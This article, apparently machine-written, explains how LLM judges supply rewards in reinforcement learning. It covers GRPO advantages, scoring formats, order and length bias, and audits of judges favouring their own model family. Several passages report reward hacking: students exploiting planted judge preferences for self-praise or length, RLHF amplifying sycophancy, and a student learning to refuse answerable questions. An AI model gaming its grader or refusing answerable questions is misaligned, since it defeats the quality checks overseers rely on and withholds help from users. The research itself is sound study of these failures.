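# LLM judges as reward functions for tasks without checkable answers, and how to choose the judge

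## How a judge model's score becomes a training reward

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a grader assigns it a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely.

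A few lines of code can grade some tasks, but for many others, such as giving advice or writing essays, no code can tell a good answer from a bad one. Developers therefore use another language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. Because judges tend to favour text like their own, common advice is to choose one from a different model family than the model that wrote the synthetic training examples. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their training data and design, such as Qwen or Llama. How useful this advice is depends on how the training run uses the judge's score.

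### A task with an answer key and a task without one

Suppose the question is how long four pumps need to empty a tank that three pumps empty in eight hours. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning and ends with "6 hours". A program extracts the 6, compares it with the stored answer, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training on this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy to write.

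Now suppose a user has just become the manager of her former colleagues and asks for advice about one who keeps missing deadlines. There is no stored answer to compare replies with. Two excellent replies may have hardly a sentence in common, and a poor reply may contain all the right keywords. *Tournament Style RL*, a paper on training for such tasks, also includes stories, jokes, supportive advice and web-page design in this class. Judges can also grade a middle group described by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues in *RLLM*: mathematics and physics problems that have a correct answer, but one that simple rules cannot reliably recognise.

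### Three roles and one training step

Training involves three models. A data generator writes synthetic examples, the student (the model being trained) first learns by imitating them, and a judge then scores what the student writes. All three can come from one developer, as in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), where one Anthropic model wrote and revised example answers, another learned from the revisions, and a third compared the results. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, used a Qwen student and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the judge.

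The student copies whole sentences from the data generator, but from the judge it usually gets only one number per answer and, as *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) points out, no text. The judge's preferences can therefore affect the student only through how the judge ranks the student's own answers.

A training step for the manager's question begins when the student writes several answers, sampled at random so that they differ. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, sample eight per question, and Gunjal and colleagues sample 16. A program pastes the question and one answer at a time into a fixed judge prompt, and the judge returns a score. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the prompt contains rules on precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and the score is a whole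 number from 0 to 9. Once every answer has a score, the algorithm turns the scores into advantages and updates the student.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed a second network, typically about as large as the student, to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO drops that network and uses the student's other answers to the same question as the yardstick. For n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer i is

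Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Subtracting the group's average reward from an answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, gives the answer's advantage. If four answers score 8, 7, 5 and 4, the average is 6, the standard deviation is about 1.58, and the advantages are roughly +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26.

The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) more likely if it belongs to an answer with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative. Let ρ be a token's probability under the student as it now stands, divided by its probability under the version of the student that wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the average, over all tokens, of

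min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, so changing a probability by a large amount in one step brings no extra gain. Many runs also subtract a penalty that grows as the student moves away from its starting point, though Liu and colleagues left it out after finding that it did not help. All tokens in an answer carry the same advantage, so if the answer as a whole did well, the update reinforces its clumsy opening sentence along with the good advice.

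The advantage formula matters a good deal for the choice of judge, because only score differences within a group count. If a judge takes two points off every answer in the example, the scores become 6, 5, 3 and 2, but the advantages stay the same. A uniform bonus for one model family's prose would also cancel out, since all the answers in a group come from the same student. Favouritism does change the advantages when the judge gives extra points to the student's answers that sound most like the judge's own writing.

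The division also magnifies small gaps. Scores of 6.2, 6.1, 5.9 and 5.8 produce the same advantages as 8, 7, 5 and 4, so nearly equal scores give as strong a training signal as widely spread ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related effect for right-or-wrong rewards, where questions that the student nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong have a low standard deviation and so yield larger advantages. When all the scores are equal, the student learns nothing from them. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a version of this for a judge's score that multiplies or supplements another reward, and notes that a judge with nearly constant scores comes close to the same failure.

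### Getting a number out of a judge

The simplest format is a whole-number score, which any judge that can output a number can produce. Liu and colleagues use a scale of 0 to 9, Gunjal and colleagues use 1 to 10, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses 1 to 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 to get a reward between 0 and 1. These scores are coarse, so a judge that gives most competent advice a 7 will produce many ties, and ties carry no information in GRPO. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that single scores may miss subtle differences between answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

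A finer number is available underneath the digit. Before a language model writes a token it assigns a probability to every token it might write, and the printed 7 is only one draw from that distribution. The expected score uses all of it:

s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x runs over the possible scores and p(x) is the judge's probability for each, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A judge that gives 40% to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 10% to 8 has an expected score of 6.7. Expected scores can therefore distinguish two answers that would both have received a 7, which is why Liu and colleagues adopted them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the average of the distribution worked better than its most likely value whether the judge scored answers singly, in pairs or in lists. The gain is smaller for a judge that writes out its reasoning first,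 because it then gives nearly all the probability to one score.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer is correct or harmful, the corresponding number is

P = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

with each term adding up the different spellings of the word. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained a judge to answer "Yes" or "No" and used the probability of "Yes" as its score, on the ground that this retains the judge's confidence. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the bare verdict as a one-bit degradation of this number which throws away most of its power to rank answers.

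Reducing a judge's probability to a pass or fail can do real damage in reinforcement learning. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained student models on a commercial safety judge that returns the probability p that a reply is harmful. The reward was 1 − p in 11 runs. In two others, it was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They then used a separate model to identify harmful replies and counted those the judge had confidently passed as safe. As a proportion of all replies to harmful requests, these fell in all 11 runs with the probability and rose in both runs with the threshold. Two runs on one student are thin evidence, and safety is narrower than good advice. Still, the mechanism is easy to see, because under a threshold a reply at 0.49 earns as much as one at 0.01, so the student has no incentive to reduce p further once it is below 0.5.

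A judge's probability also can't be read as its chance of being right, because judges' scores are known to be overconfident, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes. Bai and colleagues saw this when their judge reasoned in writing before choosing between two replies. Its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, and the trained model behaved better when they clamped them to between 40 and 60 percent.

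Comparison avoids the absolute scale altogether. The judge reads two answers and picks the better one, and an answer's reward is its win rate against the others in its group:

rᵢ = (number of the other answers that answer i beats) / (n − 1)

The number of pairwise judgments grows roughly with the square of the group size. Eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 judgments if the judge reads every pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues report that training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long as with single scores. Whitehouse and colleagues describe a variant that picks one answer at random as a pivot and compares the rest only with it, which reduces the 56 judgments to 14. *ArenaRL* (2026) runs a tournament and converts each answer's rank into a reward, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst.

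When the reward is an answer's win rate against others in its group, every win for one answer is a loss for another, so the average reward is always one half, however much the student improves. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress by comparing the student with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. *Tournament Style RL* uses fixed opponents in the reward itself. It ranks a small set of reference answers before training, and the student's score is the share of comparisons with them that it wins.

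The last format is the rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Gunjal and colleagues combine the verdicts as

r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they phrase as mistakes the answer avoids. A rubric for the manager might ask whether the reply recommends a private conversation first (essential), suggests finding out why the deadlines slip (important), offers an opening line (optional) and avoids recommending a public reprimand (pitfall). A reply that does everything except offer the opening line earns 2.6 out of 2.9, or about 0.90. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that also allows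 negative weights. There an undesirable feature earns the answer its weight by being absent, and the denominator adds up the weights without their signs.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which lets the judge decide how to weigh the items. Both versions need a rubric for each prompt, and when there are tens of thousands of prompts, a model writes them. They used GPT-4o and o3-mini, which wrote 7 to 20 items per prompt. The preferences of the model that writes the rubric can therefore shape the reward too, and advice about which model family to choose for the judge doesn't cover that model.

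The formats make different demands:

| Format | What the judge must supply | Judgments for eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number score | A digit | 8 |
| Expected score | The probability of each possible score | 8 |
| Probability of "Yes" | The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | 8 |
| Win rate within the group | A choice between two answers | 28, or 56 in both orders |
| Rubric, item by item | A yes or no on each item | 80 for a ten-item rubric |

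Scoring formats that use token probabilities limit the choice of judge to models that expose them. A developer who runs an open-weight judge locally can read the probability of every token. A commercial interface returns only what the provider allows, and *Auditing the Judge* used one that reports only the 20 most likely tokens. Switching to a judge from another model family can therefore mean giving up a scoring format that relies on these probabilities.

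### Judging with and without a reference answer

A reference-free judge gets the question and the student's answer. A reference-based judge also gets an answer known or believed to be good, and instructions to grade the student's answer against it. In the pump example the reference is "6 hours", but in the manager example it can only be one of many good replies. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the references came from experts or from stronger language models. References written by a model are another way for a model's habits to affect the reward.

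Giving a judge a reference solution can greatly reduce how often it accepts wrong answers, even on easy questions. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with candidate answers, each in two orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when told to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Zhou (2026) describes the general problem in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*: a reference-free judge that starts from a candidate answer scores how plausible the answer is, so a plausible wrong answer can still score well.

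Rubrics fall between giving the judge a reference answer and giving it none. In Gunjal and colleagues' work, models wrote the rubrics using reference answers, so the judge received the content of the reference as a checklist without reading the reference itself. A rubric whose only item is "matches the known answer" is the same as the usual correctness check for maths problems.

### Four places where a judge can act

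Reinforcement learning is only one use of a judge, and the worry about model families takes a different form in each.

A judge can filter synthetic data before the student trains on it. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for maths called rejection sampling, which keeps only the sampled solutions that reach the correct result and fine-tunes on them. Without an answer key, the cut-off has to be based on a judge's score. If the data generator wrote the samples, the judge is grading that model's text directly, and any bias toward it affects which samples the student learns to imitate.

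A judge can label preference pairs. It reads two answers to one prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, and the student then trains on the pairs, often by direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a student can learn from such pairs without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. For each pair, training minimises

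−log σ( β · log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

where π is the probability that the student gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model (usually the student before this training), σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the student stays to the reference. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In the basic version the judge finishes its work before training begins, and each pair carries a single choice.

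In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers from the student at every step. In each run by Lee, Moon and colleagues, it scored 76,800 answers. The judge sees only the student's text, so it can favour the data generator only through what the student learned from that generator. The larger difference from filtering and labelling is that the student changes in response to the scores. If the judge overrates some feature, training pushes the student to produce more of it. The result is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

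Finally, a judge can evaluate the finished student, but this is a problem if the same judge supplied the training rewards. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubric rewards beat direct 1–10 scores by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. But gpt-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so if the student had learned to raise gpt-4o-mini's scores without improving its answers, that would count as progress. Their gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is much less exposed to this problem. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, later used one model for rewards and a separate panel of three judges from different families only for evaluation.

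### How judges came to supply rewards

Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, was the first widely known system of this kind. Until then, training an assistant to be harmless had meant paying people to compare pairs of replies. Bai and colleagues instead gave each pair to a language model as options (A) and (B), along with one of 16 written principles, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They trained a preference model on 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then used that model's scores as the reward. Using the probabilities as training labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

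The term "LLM-as-a-judge" spread with the MT-Bench paper by Zheng and colleagues in June 2023, which was about evaluation. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. That September, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback student's summaries to those of a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback student, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper also tested a method without a separate reward model, in which a language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training and the expected score became the reward. This avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from the student's early answers and become less accurate as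 the student changes. Raters preferred the resulting student to the baseline 74% of the time.

In both of these founding studies, the judge and the student came from the same developer, and in one experiment at Google they started as the same model. Human raters still found clear improvements, which shows that a judge from the student's own family can work. Neither study compared it with a judge from another family, so we don't know whether one would have done worse.

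Researchers began using judges in reinforcement learning on a large scale after verifiable rewards had worked in mathematics and code, and they wanted to use the same algorithm for everything else. In 2025, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* used reference-based judges to extend it to more subjects, and *Rubrics as Rewards* applied it to medicine and science. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* covers the literature on rubric rewards, including systems that mine rubrics from the web for open-ended questions. By November 2026 the practice was common enough that Yue, in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to study what a student picks up from its judge.

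### Order bias and length bias

Zheng and colleagues also described the judges' systematic errors, two of which matter for any judge, whatever its family. Order bias, which they call position bias, is a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. They showed the judges pairs of very similar answers, generated with GPT-3.5, in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, and Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75%. The test is harsh, since even people could hardly tell some of the pairs apart. An easy remedy is to ask twice with the order reversed, then either average the two results, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues did, or count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Scoring one answer at a time avoids the problem.

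Length bias (also called verbosity bias) is a preference for longer answers that are no better. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Those models are obsolete, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds both biases in recent judges that handle images as well as text, and length bias is the worse of the two.

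Length bias is a more dangerous source of reward errors than order bias. Order bias mostly adds noise if a program shuffles the order. Length bias always pushes scores in the same direction, and a student can exploit it by writing more. Neither reversing the order nor scoring answers one at a time reduces it. It also differs between model families, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), so a correction that works for one provider's judge may fail for another's. A developer who switches to a judge from another family to avoid self-preference, a judge's habit of overrating its own output, also gets a different length bias.

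## The case for a judge from another model family

The advice to choose a judge from another model family depends on six linked premises. Testing each one requires a different kind of experiment, and most papers test only one or two.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| A judge overrates text it finds familiar | Compare the judge's verdicts with people's on the same fixed answers |
| Models of one family find the same text familiar | Measure how predictable each judge finds text from its own family and from others |
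| A student writes like its data generator | Train students on data from different generators and see whether a classifier can tell them apart |
| A judge related to the generator therefore overrates the student | Have related and unrelated judges score the same students |
| Training amplifies what the judge overrates | Run reinforcement learning with a known bias in the judge and track it in the student's answers |
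| An unrelated judge does not share the taste | Repeat the run with a judge from another family and change nothing else |

The advice depends on all six. For example, if judges favour their own family but training does not amplify this favouritism, an unrelated judge is useful for evaluation but makes little difference as a source of rewards.

### From familiar text to a biased reward

Perplexity is the standard measure of how familiar a text is to a model. It is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability that the model gives each token, so lower perplexity means the text is more familiar. A perplexity of 2 means the tokens had a geometric mean probability of one half. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared judges' choices between pairs of chatbot answers with human votes on the same pairs. Four of the six open models tested this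 way favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge or another model had written that answer.

The argument applies to students only because of that last finding. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges did no better than guessing at picking out answers by students trained on their data, so a judge that favoured only text it recognised as its own would have little reason to favour a student. But text can be familiar to a judge without the judge recognising it as its own. Familiarity doesn't explain all self-preference, though. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own answers among the quarter that each found most predictable, clearly on programming tasks and very slightly on health questions. The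 favouritism was stronger for answers that the judge identified as its own. Some self-preference therefore probably depends on recognition, and that part would not extend to a student's answers.

In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families found answers from their own family more predictable than answers from the others. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for their own family's answers and −1.38 for the rest (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Judges also gave their own family extra support, and controlling for predictability reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. The paper treats this result as descriptive, not causal. A judge might find an answer predictable for the same reasons that it finds it good.

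Students pick up their generator's style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on a Llama model's answers and another on a Gemma model's, and a classifier could then tell the two students apart with 98.9% accuracy. When the paper instead fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. After this kind of training, a student's style depends more on the model that generated its data than on its own family, which is why the advice is to compare the judge with the generator.

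Li and colleagues call the resulting score inflation "preference leakage". They had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping the content. The inflation fell by about half when the generators and judges were GPT and Gemini models, and by about a fifth when they were Llama and Gemini models. Style therefore explains some of the favouritism but leaves much of it unexplained.

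The most direct evidence that training amplifies a bias comes from biases that researchers plant on purpose. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs in which the judge had one added preference, for certain words, a format, a tone or self-praise. The student model learned to exploit that preference in six of eight runs. Yue found that training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to long answers on new questions in all eight runs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of the bias toward agreeing with the user. It derives a single statistic of the preference data that determines whether the learned reward favours agreement, and so whether training increases it.

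A student can even exaggerate its judge's bias against one kind of question. In Yue's experiments, the student answered factual questions or said "I don't know". One judge rejected 84% of a student's correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, and 46% of those about present-day states. After training, the student declined to answer 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

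The last premise is the hardest to test, since doing so takes at least two full training runs. Kim and Choi tested a closely related question, whether a student picks up a hidden trait of its judge from the scores alone. On a scale where zero means no transfer, the average over 46 set-ups was 0.016 when the judge was built on the student's own model, and 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it came from another family. That is encouraging, but the test was of judges and students, so it supports a claim about judges and data generators only by analogy.

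### When favouritism changes what the student learns

Suppose the student writes four replies to the new manager who asked about missed deadlines, and an unbiased judge would score them 6, 7, 5 and 6. The third reply is the worst and also sounds the most like the data generator. The table shows how different biases in the judge affect GRPO.

| What the judge does | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
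| Scores without bias | 6, 7, 5, 6 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| Adds 1 to every reply | 7, 8, 6, 7 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| Adds 1 to the third reply only | 6, 7, 6, 6 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Adds 2 to the third reply only | 6, 7, 7, 6 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |

A bonus cancels out if every reply gets it, as the uniform penalty did earlier. If only the third reply, which is the worst, gets a two-point bonus, GRPO reinforces it exactly as much as the best reply and pushes down two decent replies that the judge scored correctly. The third reply's advantage becomes positive once its bonus exceeds one and a third points.

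Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give the algebra behind this. If a judge's score is the true quality plus an error, the gap that GRPO sees between an answer and its group's average is

observed gap = true gap + (the answer's error − the group's average error)

In the last row of the table, the errors are 0, 0, 2 and 0, with an average of 0.5. The third reply's true gap of −1 becomes −1 + (2 − 0.5) = +0.5, the same as the best reply's. Any error common to the whole group drops out of the bracket. The paper, which is about random errors, warns that they can flip the sign of an advantage when they are about as large as the true gap. By its formula, if the noise varies as much as true quality does, an answer one standard deviation from the average of a group of eight gets an advantage of the wrong sign about 14% of the time. Random errors partly average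 out over a run because their direction varies between questions, while favouritism keeps pushing in the same direction.

GRPO magnifies small gaps between scores, so a judge's slight preference for the generator's style can decide which answer GRPO reinforces when the answers hardly differ in quality. If four answers all deserve a 6 and the judge gives one of them 6.1, that answer's advantage is 1.73 and the others each get −0.58.

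For any of this to happen, the student's answers to the same question have to differ in the feature that the judge likes. If half of all answers have the feature, nearly every group of eight contains some with it and some without. If 99% or only 1% have it, about 8% of groups are mixed in this way. The researchers suspect that students failed to exploit two planted biases because the favoured tone and format were too rare in their answers. A student that has copied its generator's style completely also gives a related judge hardly any stylistic differences to reward. Real students will fall between these extremes, but thorough imitation should weaken the bias in training even while it inflates the student's scores overall.

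A constant bias toward one model can still distort evaluation. If a judge adds a point to everything the student writes and nothing to a rival's answers, a student that deserves 6.0 beats a rival that deserves 6.5. A judge that overrates related students on a leaderboard would therefore not necessarily train them badly. Researchers choosing a reward judge should compare candidates' advantages as well as their raw scores. In *DRT* (2026), a study of training models to reason about images, judges from two other families correlated with a Qwen judge at 0.94 to 0.95 on rewards, but at 0.88 to 0.90 on advantages.

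### What could be wrong with the argument

A judge from another model family has its own style preferences. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used different models to write demonstrations, learn from them, measure features and judge, yet it still warns that the judge's style preferences remain. Two of the four models, Gemma and Gemini, come from Google, so the setup is less varied than it looks. A developer who changes families replaces a preference for the generator's style with some other preference. Whether this helps depends on whether the new preference is weaker, or at least varies less among the student's answers.

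The outside judge may also be worse at judging. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) sought an evaluation judge unrelated to any of its other models and tested candidates on pairs with known better answers. It chose GLM-5.1, which picked the better answer in 70%, 60% and 65% of cases on three datasets, and rejected a commercial model that scored 80% and 65% on two of these but 50% on the mathematics pairs. The paper describes GLM-5.1's results as clearly above chance, but this overstates the evidence, since two of the datasets had only 20 pairs each and 60% of 20 is 12. A judge that is wrong on a third of pairs could easily do more harm than a mild family preference. With a good rubric, though, a reward judge may need less capability than one would expect. *QUBRIC* (2026) found a 32-billion-parameter judge competitive with a 235-billion-parameter one.

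Because developers train on one another's outputs, a judge that nominally belongs to one family can have another family's preferences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4's verdicts and another on GPT-3.5's. They then tested both on pairs in which the worse answer came from GPT-4, which had been instructed to write badly. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts chose the better answer 18% of the time and the other judge 27%, although the first was slightly more accurate on ordinary benchmarks. Another hint that families overlap comes from the classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, which attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT when Grok was not among its options.

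Models from the same family can share mistakes as well as preferences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves, especially from models of the same provider. This favours a judge from another family, but Yue found that judges from different developers also share mistakes. When one of four such judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three rejected it too in 76–88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem.

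Finally, a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) calls self-preference legitimate if judges from other families also prefer the answer, and illegitimate otherwise. In the manager example, if the third reply deserved a 7, the extra two points would be a correction, and an outside judge that left them out would be biased. But this definition assumes that outside judges can be trusted, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish. Checking the preference against human labels or an answer key avoids this circularity.

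### Three rules that often pass for one

Discussions of judge choice conflate three rules: the judge should not be the model being trained, it should not come from that model's family, and it should not also be used for evaluation. These rules prevent different problems, and a project can follow one while breaking another.

The weakest rule is that the judge should not be the model that wrote the output. Anthropic's developer guide *Define success criteria and build evaluations* calls this "generally best practice", although the sample code under that comment uses Claude Opus 5.5 for both jobs. The rule addresses self-preference but not family preference, since another Claude model would satisfy it.

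The rule against using the same family is stricter, but it must specify which model the judge is compared with. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, drops any judge that shares a vendor with the model under test. In training, that would mean comparing the judge with the student, while the argument about synthetic data compares it with the data generator. These comparisons can conflict. If a Qwen student is trained on GPT data, the first rules out a Qwen judge and the second rules out a GPT judge. *Towards Spec Learning* uses a judge from a different family than both the student and the generator, which is safest where a good enough third family exists.

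Using a different judge for evaluation helps a developer notice when the student has learned to match the training judge's preferences, though it doesn't change the reward. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a large Qwen model supplied rewards for a small Qwen student, and Claude Opus 4.7 evaluated the result. This set-up follows the rules on using separate models and a separate evaluator, but breaks the rule on using separate families. The researchers acknowledged that the student might be learning Qwen's favoured phrases and hedges instead of better caregiving, so they rescored its output with a DeepSeek judge. Lee, Moon and colleagues warn that an evaluation judge similar to the reward judge can have the same blind spot, and their protocol adds a second evaluation judge as a check.

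## Do judges favour text from their own family?

Researchers can test for family preference without training anything. They collect answers from several models, have judges from several families score every answer, and check whether each judge scores its own family's answers higher than the other judges do. Most of these audits find some family preference, but its size varies widely, and in a few cases a judge scores its own family lower than the other judges do.

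### From self-recognition to familiarity

The early audits looked at judges scoring their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. Given only a simple prompt, all three models they tested could tell their own text from other text more than half the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to become better or worse at recognising their own text, the models' preference for it rose or fell accordingly.

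Wataoka and colleagues found that most judges favour text that is predictable to them, even when they did not write it. It is therefore plausible that judges also favour text from other models in their family. Stopping models from judging themselves would be enough if the bias came entirely from judges recognising their own text.

### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge may often pick its own family's answers because that family writes good ones. Awuni and colleagues designed their audit around this problem. They took 194 prompts from three public sets of chat questions and collected answers from four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared all six pairings of families in both orders, giving 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers, so any favouritism would be family preference rather than self-preference.

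Their measure is support, the share of comparisons that a judge awards to a family's answers. If the verdict changes when the two answers swap order, each answer gets half. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others can be a very misleading test of favouritism, as the table shows. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Same judge's support for the other families | Other judges' support for this family | Apparent bias | Corrected lift |
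|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 48.6 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.6 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families by the same amount, 7.6 percentage points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 62.0%, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Because Qwen writes better answers than Yi, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair if each is assessed only on the win rate it gives its own family.

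The algebra is short. Write the support that judge j gives to candidate family c as

P(j, c) = ½ + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b is the family's general strength, averaged over all judges, and g is the extra support from this particular judge. Both terms average zero across the four families. Comparing one judge's support for different families gives 4/3 × (b + g), which mixes bias with quality. Comparing different judges' support for one family gives 4/3 × g, because b is the same for all of them and drops out. In the data, the first measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' ability, as estimated from their wins and losses. For the second it was −0.24.

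The corrected lift is positive for all four families and averages 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. It stayed positive in all 72 variations of the analysis, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and removing the Qwen judge cut it to 3.7. The lift's direction is therefore much more certain than its size. To show how such a lift can affect results, the researchers compared a balanced panel of four judges with panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate, and the result changed in 18.5% of comparisons.

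Comparing judges with each other controls for text quality only if the other judges are right on average. As an outside check, three researchers with graduate training in language processing labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The team dropped one researcher, whose labels hardly agreed with the others', and kept the 266 pairs on which the other two agreed. Adding these human verdicts to the statistical model left the effect of family almost unchanged (a coefficient of 0.382, against 0.370 without them). That is reassuring, but the human labels are noisy. The two remaining researchers disagreed on a third of the pairs, and both could have missed small differences in quality.

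Answer order was a bigger problem than family. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when the judge was Gemma. Random indecision can't produce rates this high. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. The Gemma judge's rate is what one would expect from a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time. A developer who used it for pairwise rewards and showed each pair in only one order would mostly be rewarding students for where their answers happened to appear.

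Order bias also hides family preference, because when swapping the order reverses the verdict, each side gets half a win and the pair adds nothing to the lift. Among pairs with the same winner in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points. The researchers don't treat this as a better estimate, because the more consistent judges, especially Qwen, supply more of those pairs.

### Why the audits disagree

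*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge explanations of how parts of a language model work, and found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. A judge that gives scores, unlike one that picks between two answers, can be generous to every model. The Gemini judge gave higher quality scores than the GPT judge to explanations by GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, and by about the same amount for each. GPT-5.4's explanations averaged 0.58 from the Gemini judge and 0.48 from the GPT judge, so that gap is not evidence that the GPT judge was hard on its own family. On a second measure, task accuracy, each judge gave its own family 0.05 or 0.06 more than the other judge did, but the ranking stayed the same.

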